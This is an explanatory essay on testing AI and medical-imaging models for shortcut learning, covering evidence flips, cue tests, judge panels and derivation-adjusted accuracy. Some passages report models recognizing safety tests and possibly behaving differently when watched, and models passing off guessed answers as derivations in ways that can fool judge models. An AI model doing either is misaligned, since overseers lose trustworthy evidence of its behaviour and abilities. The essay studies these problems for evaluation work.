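| Model | All four correct, plain prompt | All four correct, with the extra step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 87.5% |

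Qwen's answer accuracy was 73.8% with both prompts, so accuracy alone would not have shown the harm from the extra step. With that step, Qwen declined to answer only 8 of the 40 questions whose supporting evidence was missing, and it mislabelled most of the others as having conflicting evidence. Llama became more accurate, but it answered 77.5% of the conflicting versions without flagging the conflict.

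Gemini gave an answer to only two of the 40 conflicting versions, so a capable model can do well when the instructions allow it to report a conflict. However, the passages are short, the contradictions are plain, and there is no reason to trust one source over another. In practice, a reader might resolve the conflict by checking which document is newer or more authoritative.

### Swapped medical images

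Gu and colleagues, the Microsoft team that removed images from medical questions, also replaced some of the images. They chose 40 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* whose answers depended closely on the image. For each, they substituted an image that made one of the wrong options correct and left the text unchanged.

| Model | Correct with the original image | Correct with the substituted image |
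|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

The team sees the drops as evidence that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers instead of interpreting the images in context. But GPT-5 must often have changed its diagnosis to fit the new image, because it scored 51.7%. If it had always kept its old answer, it would have been right only on questions it had originally answered wrong, so it could have scored at most about 17%.

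The substituted images may also have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Journals presumably choose images that show a condition clearly, and the replacements might show theirs less clearly. GPT-4o's small improvement counts slightly against this explanation, but it was only two questions out of 40, and the model did poorly on both sets.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish these causes, because a model that keeps the old diagnosis and one that misreads the new image as a third condition both score zero. An evaluator should also report how often the model keeps its old answer. Using each image twice, once as the original for one question and once as the replacement for another, would also help. If scores were still lower on the replacements, image difficulty could not be the reason.

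### Rewarding correct answers on medical images

Developers often train models by rewarding correct final answers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When a question includes an image, the reward is the same whether the model used the image or guessed from the question's wording. Zafar, Murali and Vashist, members of a research community run by the AI company Cohere, tested in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) whether this training changes how much models depend on images.

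They compared three versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B: one without medical training, one trained with rewards on text-only medical questions, and one trained with rewards on medical questions with images. Each version answered 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks, first with the correct image, then with a blank grey image, and finally with a random image from the same benchmark.

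| Version | Correct with the correct image | Answer changed with a random image |
|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 48.2% |
| Rewards on text questions | 56.2% | 50.0% |
| Rewards on image questions | 58.8% | 39.8% |

Training on image questions increased the number of correct answers by about nine out of 400, which could be luck. The number of changed answers fell by about 34 out of 400, which is harder to attribute to chance. The effect was clearest on PMC-VQA, whose training questions had supplied the rewards. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 50% to 57% with the correct images, but from 25% to 44% with random ones. The model had probably learned patterns in the wording of the questions and options that work whatever the image shows.

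A random swap cannot justify Zafar and colleagues' conclusion that the trained model ignored the image entirely in 60.2% of its answers because, unlike with a flip, nobody has checked which answer the new image supports. If the question is "Is the liver normal?" and both scans show a normal liver, a model that examines each one carefully should answer "yes" twice.

The study also lacks a null edit, so some of the changed answers may have been due to instability rather than a response to the image. On the VQA-RAD benchmark, the version trained on text and the version trained on images both scored 63%. With random images, the text-trained version changed 42% of its answers and lost 14 points of accuracy, while the image-trained version changed only 29% but lost 17 points. A larger share of the image-trained version's changes may therefore have been responses to the image.

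The most striking result comes from PathVQA, a set of microscope images, on which the version trained on text scored 56% with the correct images and 65% with random ones. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes the correct image as a distraction. This result is also the least certain. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the correct image to 5 points better, so there may be no difference.

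### Evidence bypass and paired training

Checked flips provide firmer evidence that training can raise accuracy while making a model less responsive to evidence. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities a larger "teacher" model gives to each next token. The student had 4 billion parameters and answered questions about research papers.

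For each test question, the researchers changed the one fact in the paper that determined the answer and updated every other mention of it. Reviewers then checked that the edited paper supported only the new answer. The researchers call it *evidence bypass* when a model answers correctly when given the original paper and then gives the same answer when given the edited one.

| Result | Before distillation | After standard distillation | After paired training |
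|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Correct on the flipped paper | 44.5% | 39.2% | 42.7% |
| Kept the old answer after the flip | 20.1% | 35.8% | 25.9% |
| Correctly declined after withdrawal | 22.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |

The third row counts only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original paper, so each column covers a slightly different set. As a share of all questions, bypass rose from about 10% (0.490 × 0.201) to 19% (0.524 × 0.358). Accuracy on the original papers also rose, from 49.0% to 52.4%, so an evaluator who tested only those papers would have seen the improvement but not the increase in bypass.

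After distillation, accuracy on null edits, which only paraphrased the paper, rose almost as much as on the originals, so the student had not become sensitive to small changes of wording. Bypass rose by about 20 points in the quarter of questions where the student had already most strongly favoured the original answer without seeing the paper, and by about 5 points in the quarter where that preference was weakest. Distillation seems to have strengthened answers that the student was already inclined to give.

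In ordinary training, each question comes with one paper, so a student that reads the paper and one that remembers the answer can earn the same score. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the student on pairs of papers that support different answers to the same question. Alongside the usual distillation, they added a penalty for each paper:

penalty = max(0, *m* − *s*(supported answer) + *s*(other answer))

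Here *s* is the average log probability that the student gives to the tokens of an answer, and *m* is a margin, set at 0.20. If the supported answer scores −0.5 and the other −0.6, the supported one leads by 0.1. That is 0.1 short of the margin, so the penalty is 0.1. The two answers swap roles in the second paper, so a student that always prefers the same answer gets a penalty on at least one of the papers.

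Paired training kept 85% of the gain in accuracy on the original papers and recovered 66% of the loss on the flipped ones, but the student still kept its old answer more often than before distillation. The effects were in the same direction on a second set of papers and with a smaller student. The experiments do not show whether much larger models behave this way.

The researchers got better results when they showed the teacher, but not the student, the exact passage containing the answer. The student's accuracy rose to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the flipped ones, and bypass fell to 14.8%. Training can therefore raise accuracy without making the student rely less on the evidence. However, someone must mark the decisive passage in every training paper.

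Another fix is to reward a model directly for obtaining useful evidence. *CARE-3D* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an agent that answers questions about three-dimensional scenes by calling tools to locate objects. Before this training, the agent answered as though a pillow were on a bed even when it was on a sofa, and replacing the tool's output with a placeholder did not change the answer. The researchers added a reward for tool outputs that made the correct answer more probable than the placeholder did. Agents trained this way did better on two benchmarks than agents rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. But the reward compares evidence with no evidence, as tests that withhold evidence do, so it does not directly train the agent to change its answer when the evidence contradicts what it expects.

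## Changing cues that should not affect the answer

In a cue test, the evaluator leaves the required evidence alone and changes something that should not affect the answer, such as the mark a scanner leaves on an X-ray. This is the reverse of a flip, which changes the evidence and leaves any shortcut in place. The model may change its answer if it relies on the mark, but not if it relies on the evidence.

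Suppose that hospital A has two scanners. The one in intensive care stamps a square in the corner of each image, and the one in the outpatient clinic stamps a circle. Pneumonia is more common in intensive care, so the square has become a sign of pneumonia. The evaluator can change this cue in several ways:

- Remove it, by painting over the square.
- Add it, by stamping a square on an unmarked X-ray of healthy lungs.
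- Reverse it, by replacing the square with a circle.

Reversal works best when the white patch and the square are each enough to make the model answer "pneumonia". Painting over the square would then leave the answer unchanged, because the patch alone is enough. Replacing the square with a circle, which points to a different answer, makes the model follow either the mark or the patch.

Any edit can disturb a model, so the evaluator also needs a control, such as an equally large edit elsewhere in the image. Suppose the model recognizes pneumonia in 180 of 200 X-rays with squares, in 176 after the control edit, and in 120 after the evaluator replaces the squares with circles. Changing the mark then accounts for a loss of 56 correct answers (176 − 120), or 28% of the 200 X-rays. The evaluator should also record what the model answered instead. If nearly all the lost answers became "none of these",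 the answer the circle suggests, the model was probably following the mark. If they are scattered across the other options, the new mark may only have disturbed the model.

### A horse detector that read a photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two programs that recognize objects in photographs, a neural network and a program that used an older method called Fisher vectors. They were almost equally good at finding horses in a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, scoring 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100.

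About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag near the bottom left corner. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these pictures, the Fisher vector program no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the program classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's answer. Other researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

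The Fisher vector program could have used the tag to recognize at most a fifth of the horses, since the other photographs had none. It also used the surroundings, such as the hurdles at riding shows. It recognized boats mainly by the water below them, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

The neural network also learned a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and the network learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected its answers. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an answer. They found it only when a program sorted the heat maps into groups.

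### Pneumonia models that recognized the hospital

A cue can also be spread across the whole image. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A model that could tell the hospitals apart could therefore predict the diagnosis fairly well without using any evidence from the lungs.

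The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. They took a model trained on X-rays from both hospitals and tested it on new X-rays from each, and on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
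| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. We can roughly reproduce this figure from the full data, where about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we draw one of each at random, ranking by hospital puts them in the right order about 73% of the time. About 25% of the time they tie because both come from the same hospital. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is about 0.86.

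The model did just as well on X-rays from Indiana as on Mount Sinai's own, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 does not show that it failed to cope with new patients. Its pooled score was high because that score included comparisons between patients from different hospitals, where the model could use the hospital as a cue. Within one hospital, the cue is the same for every patient and cannot help. An evaluator could therefore have found the problem without any data from Indiana by scoring each hospital separately.

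To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
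| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital revealed nothing about the diagnosis, the model did equally well in both tests. When it revealed more, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its scores are uncertain, but the gap between the two columns was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

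Editing the images would not have removed this cue. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

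### COVID-19 models that used film markings

Early in the pandemic, developers reported that their models could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many took their positive and negative examples from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar training set. Its 408 positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and its 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letters that mark left and right, would reveal the answer.

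The models did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because journals may choose X-rays that show the disease clearly, while many patients who test positive in a hospital have no visible signs of it, which could have made the Spanish X-rays harder to classify. Simpler models had the same gap.

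DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap divided the model's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 on the positive image and multiplied them by about a million on the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the odds on the positive image as much as the marker had, and only four raised the odds on the negative image more. At least in this pair of images, swapping the markers affected the model's output far more than swapping a typical patch.

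The models may also have used real signs of disease. A second type of network, trained to make negative X-rays look positive, both changed the markers and made the lungs cloudier, so the data contained both kinds of signal.

### When both hospitals share the cue

Testing at another hospital helps because many cues are local. The style of a marker or the look of a scanner's images may predict a disease at one hospital but not at another. A model that depends on such a cue will be less accurate at the new hospital, so the evaluator does not have to know what the cue is.

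The method fails if the cue predicts the answer equally well at both hospitals. If the scanner mark in the earlier example had predicted the answer as well at hospital B as at hospital A, a model that relied on it would have been equally accurate at both, and the second test would not have exposed that reliance.

DeGrave and colleagues found signs of this problem. The position of patients' shoulders differed between positive and negative X-rays in both the original collection and the Spanish one, and moving the shoulders in an image changed the model's prediction. Networks could also identify a patient's sex from X-rays in either collection, so a model could use sex as a cue wherever more men than women had COVID-19. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease, but they did not measure how much of the rest depended on shared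 cues.

Medical practice can create a cue that exists almost everywhere. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warned that a model might learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. They argued this from the data and did not test it. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain when they are X-rayed. A model that detects only drains will find 80% of the cases at any hospital that treats patients this way, but it will miss all 20 untreated patients, the ones who still need a diagnosis.

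*Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a melanoma detection model focused on the rulers that doctors place beside lesions to measure them. If doctors at other clinics also measure the lesions that worry them most, their photographs will contain the same cue.

An evaluator can look for such cues by scoring the model on cases where the cue and the diagnosis disagree. For chest drains, these are patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, and patients with a drain whose lung has expanded again. Such cases may be rare, so the evaluator may have to search for them.

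### Finding candidate cues

An evaluator can start with the dataset's history, checking where each group of examples came from, who labelled it, which equipment produced it and how the files were processed. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. A network could tell the two groups apart perfectly, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

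An evaluator can find some cues by comparing whole groups of images. DeGrave and colleagues averaged the X-rays in each collection and found consistent differences between collections in the markers and at the borders.

Another method is to test whether the cue alone can predict the label. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a detector separates the COVID-19 cases from the others better than chance, that property is correlated with the diagnosis in the dataset. Both sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

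These methods find cues that a model could use. The evaluator still has to change a cue to test whether a particular model's answers depend on it.

### Breaking the link between a cue and the answer

Once developers know about a cue, they can choose training examples in which it no longer predicts the answer, as Zech and colleagues did when they selected X-rays so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia. Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they train a second network to predict the cue from the model's output and train the model to make this impossible. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports using this method to make a pneumonia model ignore whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The direction can be a cue because technicians usually take X-rays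 from the front when patients are too ill to stand. The resulting model did better at outside hospitals than a standard model.

Both methods need some examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. In the first COVID-19 dataset, every positive X-ray came from one source and every negative X-ray from another. A network trained to ignore the source would also have had to ignore the disease, so the only real remedy was to collect different data.

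Removing a shortcut can also make a model look worse. The balanced pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.739 on the two original hospitals, while the most unbalanced one had 0.899. A developer who tested only at those hospitals would have chosen the unbalanced model, although it did worse in Indiana.

The image classifiers in these cases are much smaller and older than today's leading models, but the problems in the data remain. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) calls shortcut learning a major reason why researchers found so few clinically usable COVID-19 imaging models a year into the pandemic, and it introduces tools that check X-ray collections before training. In their 2026 review of 36 medical studies, Aravindkumar and colleagues still ask for more testing across hospitals. Some of the best-documented shortcuts for the large models of 2025 and 2026, which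 take text as well as images, are in the wording of the question and its options.

### Sentences that share their words

HANS, a test that McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, applies the same idea to natural language inference. In ordinary training data for this task, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it, so a model can learn to look for shared words. In HANS, all the pairs share their words, but in half of them the second sentence does not follow. The test covers three versions of the shortcut:

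- **Same words:** "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not mean that the actor encouraged the lawyer.
- **Same run of words:** "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" does not mean that the senators contacted the artists.
- **Same clause:** "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" does not mean that the student waited.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several language models on 3,000 pairs of each type. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

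| Shortcut | GPT-4, follows | GPT-4, does not follow | Llama 2 13B, follows | Llama 2 13B, does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | 96.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 42.2 |
| Same run of words | 95.8 | 73.5 | 99.7 | 6.0 |
| Same clause | 96.7 | 80.0 | 95.9 | 0.8 |

Llama 2 almost always answered that the second sentence followed when it repeated a run of words or a clause from the first. A model that gave this answer to every pair would have nearly the same scores, and HANS alone cannot rule this out because every pair in it contains the cue. However, Llama 2 scored 54.3% on a balanced set of ordinary pairs with three possible answers, where giving the same answer every time would score 33.3%. Its answers on HANS were therefore at least partly a response to the shared words.

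GPT-4 had far less trouble, but a different kind of addition lowered its accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%. Yuan and colleagues took ordinary sentence pairs and attached a true but irrelevant clause, such as "and green is not red", to the second sentence. They chose these clauses because models tend to treat words such as "not" as signs of a contradiction.

This edit may have been unfair. The first sentence doesn't mention colours, so a strict reader could decide that the second sentence, once extended, no longer follows from it. That reader would answer "neither", whereas a model misled by the word "not" would answer "contradiction", so an evaluator should count the two errors separately. Odd text may also reduce accuracy by itself. When the researchers repeated phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red", five times in each item, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 67.4%.

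### Shuffled and replaced answer options

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question should not affect the answer. In the third of their medical stress tests, Gu and colleagues shuffled the options in the 175 questions that clinicians agreed require an image. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 33.1%, and o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%. With the images, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%.

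Gu and colleagues interpret the drops in score as signs that the models relied on the position of the answer options. But GPT-5's drop was only 10 questions and its rise was only 8, and the team accepts that the rise may be due to chance. The drops are slightly better evidence than the rise because every model's score fell. Repeating the test with several different shuffles would show how much of the change was due to chance.

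In the fourth test, which gave a clearer result, the team kept the correct option and replaced the wrong ones, one at a time, with irrelevant options from other questions.

| GPT-5's accuracy | Original options | All four wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Without the image | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| With the image | 66.3% | 90.9% |

Random guessing would also score 20%. The question text and the correct option had not changed, so GPT-5's advantage without the image must have depended on the original wrong options. The question writers probably chose wrong answers that resemble the right one, and a model may be able to tell which diagnosis the others were meant to resemble. GPT-5 may also have seen the same set of options in training. It is less likely to have simply remembered the right answer to each question, because it could then have picked that answer out of any set of options.

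When the image was included, replacing the wrong options made the questions easier, because a model that can recognize a skin rash can quickly rule out a broken bone. The 90.9% is therefore not a corrected measure of GPT-5's ability to read medical images. An evaluator who wanted to change the clue without changing the difficulty would need new wrong options as plausible as the originals.

In another version, Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", and GPT-5's accuracy rose by about 5 points. They conclude that the models treated "Unknown" as a weak option to rule out, not as a way to decline to answer.

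### An economics exam with a red herring

Irrelevant information can also keep a model from using reasoning it could otherwise carry out. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. A second version of each problem added a red herring, a passage of typically 37 words that looked relevant but didn't change the answer. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times each, with and without a request to explain.

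The red herring reduced accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points, and rose by a negligible 0.2 points for the other, Claude Sonnet 4. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the loss caused by the red herring.

| Models | Correct without red herring | Correct with red herring | Loss in points | Share of correct answers lost |
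|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default (17) | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the losses in points are too similar to distinguish statistically. However, models that reason by default started with more correct answers and lost a smaller share of them (last column). The last group has only five models, too few to establish whether reasoning helps.

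The red herring lowered the models' scores more on problems they had rated as easy (17.6 points) than on those they had rated as hard (6.1 points). This is partly because in 42% of the hard cases, the model had never solved the original problem, so its score could not fall. The models also rated the problems as 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale when the red herring was included, although that difference could be due to chance.

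The experiment's main weakness is that it has no version with an equally long passage of neutral text, so we can't tell whether the models followed the misleading content or whether any extra paragraph would have done similar harm. The models were about as consistent from run to run with the red herring as without it, which is some evidence against simple confusion, but a model can make the same confused mistake five times. A better test would use passages that each point to a particular wrong answer, so the evaluator could count how often the models chose it.

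Such a passage might also mislead a student who understands the economics. The loss of correct answers is therefore evidence that the models' reasoning was fragile, but not that the models had answered the original problems from memory.

### Recognizing a test

Safety tests can also contain such a cue. Evaluators place a model in a staged situation, for example one where it could misuse a password. If the model recognizes the staging, it may behave well only for that reason, and may act differently in a situation it takes to be real. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not prove that the model behaved better as a result, just as a network's ability to recognize a hospital does not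 prove that a pneumonia model used the hospital as a cue. To test for an effect, evaluators would have to compare the model's behaviour in situations that differ only in how much they look like tests. This is harder than removing a tag from a photograph, because evaluators may not know which details make a situation look like a test.

### Cues that nobody thought to test

A cue test can find only the cues that someone thought to change. The neural network that ignored the copyright tag would have passed a test that changed only the tag, although it was using the padding around aeroplanes. An evaluator who covered the metal tokens on the pneumonia X-rays might have found little change in the model's predictions and concluded that the hospital did not affect them, even though most other parts of the image also identified the hospital.

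Testing at several hospitals can reveal a local cue that nobody had identified, and checked flips can reveal that a model keeps its old answer even if nobody knows why. But a flip works only if the edit leaves the shortcut in place, which is hard to ensure when the shortcut is unknown.

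## Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

The tests described so far change an item and check whether the answer changes. They are hard to use when the required evidence is a step of reasoning, as in a mathematics problem, because the model supplies that step and the evaluator cannot remove it from the item. The evaluator can instead grade the solution the model writes. A grade based on one run cannot prove what the answer depended on, and the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. But a written solution that does not establish its answer is poor evidence that the model can do what the problem was meant to test.

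### Two separate grades

The evaluator gives each solution one grade for its answer and another for its reasoning. Ren and colleagues combine the two in *derivation-adjusted accuracy*, the share of items with a correct answer and no shortcut at the step being tested. For *N* items, let *C* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let *H* be 1 if the solution uses a shortcut and 0 if not:

- Accuracy = (sum of *C*) / *N*
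- Derivation-adjusted accuracy = (sum of *C* × (1 − *H*)) / *N*

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 problems correctly and uses a shortcut in 10 of those 50. Its accuracy is 50%, its derivation-adjusted accuracy is 40%, and a fifth of its correct answers involve a shortcut.

Whoever grades the reasoning should not know whether the answer matched the key. A grader who knows the answer is right may read a vague argument generously, and one who knows it is wrong may mistake an honest error for a shortcut. Ren and colleagues checked each final answer against the key separately, and the judge models that looked for shortcuts saw only the problem and the solution. The evaluator should also hide which model wrote each solution and shuffle the solutions before grading. Blinding is rarely complete, because an expert who follows a solution will often notice whether it is right.

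The grader needs the item's specification, including the required step and the acceptable ways to solve it. It also helps to record separately whether the reasoning establishes the answer and whether it uses the intended ability. In the earlier problem about six consecutive primes, the model's search proved the answer, so it can be called a shortcut only because it bypassed the intended ability. Derivation-adjusted accuracy gives that solution a zero, the same score as a lucky guess.

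### Shortcuts on hard science problems

One example of what Ren and colleagues call solution hacking comes from a physics problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. The task was to derive the shape from the law of elasticity. A model got stuck on the tension in the rope, recalled that the shape is a parabola, added a two-line justification, and received full credit.

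To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 300 solutions that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written for hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A first judge model had flagged 107 of them as shortcuts and passed the other 193. Twenty-one PhD experts then labelled the solutions blind, one expert per solution. They found shortcuts in 45.9% of the mathematics solutions, 26.5% of those in physics and 33.0% of those in chemistry, or 35.2% overall. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that the first judge had flagged, so these rates don't estimate how common shortcuts are in ordinary solutions.

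Experts cannot label thousands of solutions, so the team used a panel of judge models. They refined the panel's instructions with 180 of the expert labels and kept 120 to test the panel. The panel consists of the same three models and decides by majority vote. No model judges its own solution, so when one of them wrote the solution, the other two vote and must both agree to flag it.

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions. It caught 63 of the 103 expert-confirmed shortcuts (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions (17%). It caught 76% of the shortcuts in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry, where finding one often requires calculating figures for compounds that the solution never mentions. A judge that does not redo the work can also accept a false claim. In one solution, a model reported that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. The first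 judge accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1,867.

The researchers then ran the panel on 3,528 solutions from eleven models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged as shortcuts | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
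| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The panel flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers, depending on which of the eleven models gave them. GPT-5.5 ranked first on accuracy but third after the adjustment. Newer models do not always use fewer shortcuts. On a shared set of problems, the rate fell from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8.

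Shortcuts were much more common on harder problems. Counting right and wrong answers together, the panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Part of this rise occurred because some weak models were tested only on the harder problems. With only the strongest current version from each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

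Difficulty is probably not the only cause. The rate was 16% on PHYBench, a very hard physics benchmark, but 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Many of PHYBench's answers are formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers. Ren and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, that training encourages shortcuts. If developers reward a model only when its final answer is correct, guessing and checking is always a better strategy than giving up.

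### Telling models not to use shortcuts

If a model uses a shortcut on a problem it could have solved properly, telling it not to use the shortcut should produce a proper solution. Ren and colleagues tested this by adding instructions to hard problems and rerunning the three panel models. In one version, which they call the guardrail, they told the models that only reasoning that forces the answer would earn credit. The strictest version required the model to name its method before starting, then mark each key step as derived or guessed. Both versions allowed the model to reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

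| Instruction | Accuracy | Solutions flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Under the strictest instruction, the models mostly refused to answer where they had previously taken shortcuts. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models could not have solved most of those problems properly, because derivation-adjusted accuracy would otherwise have risen. On competition mathematics, which is easier, it did rise, from 51.9% to 56.2%, when the models were instructed to prove that the answer is the only possible one.

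The strictest instruction also lowered accuracy by 8.2 points and derivation-adjusted accuracy by 3.4, so about two-fifths of the net loss was in answers the panel would have accepted. In physics, where the panel had flagged few correct answers, derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. Some models apparently declined problems they could have solved.

The drop in flagged solutions may also overstate the improvement. The researchers built the instructions and the panel from the same expert labels, so the instructions describe roughly what the panel checks for. A model could use them to present a guess as a derivation, and the panel missed 39% of shortcuts even when models didn't have the instructions. Experts would have to label a sample of the new solutions to find out how often this happened.

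### Correcting for the judges' errors

Because the panel makes mistakes, the share of solutions it flags differs from the true share of shortcuts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for such mistakes with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The paper applies the formula to judge models that grade answers, but it also works for estimating the share of shortcuts.

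Let *c* be the share of real shortcuts that the judges catch, *f* the share of clean solutions that they wrongly flag, and *t* the true share of shortcuts. The share of solutions flagged is then:

*p* = *ct* + *f*(1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

*t* = (*p* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Missed shortcuts lower the flagged share, and false flags raise it. The two errors cancel when the true share of shortcuts, *t*, equals *f* / (1 − *c* + *f*), where *c* is the fraction of shortcuts the panel catches and *f* is the fraction of other solutions it wrongly flags. With the panel's rates of 61% and 17%, this is 0.17 / 0.56, or about 30%. The panel undercounts shortcuts if the true share is above 30% and overcounts them if it is below.

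For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions are shortcuts. The panel would flag 61 of them and 153 of the 900 clean solutions, a total of 214, which is more than twice the true number. If 500 were shortcuts, it would flag 305 of them and 85 of the clean solutions, a total of 390, which is too few.

Ren and colleagues describe all their shortcut rates as lower bounds, because in the experts' sample the panel missed more shortcuts (40) than it wrongly flagged clean solutions (32). But 35% of that sample were shortcuts, which is above the 30% threshold. Applying the correction to the three levels of difficulty gives:

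| Problems | Flagged | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
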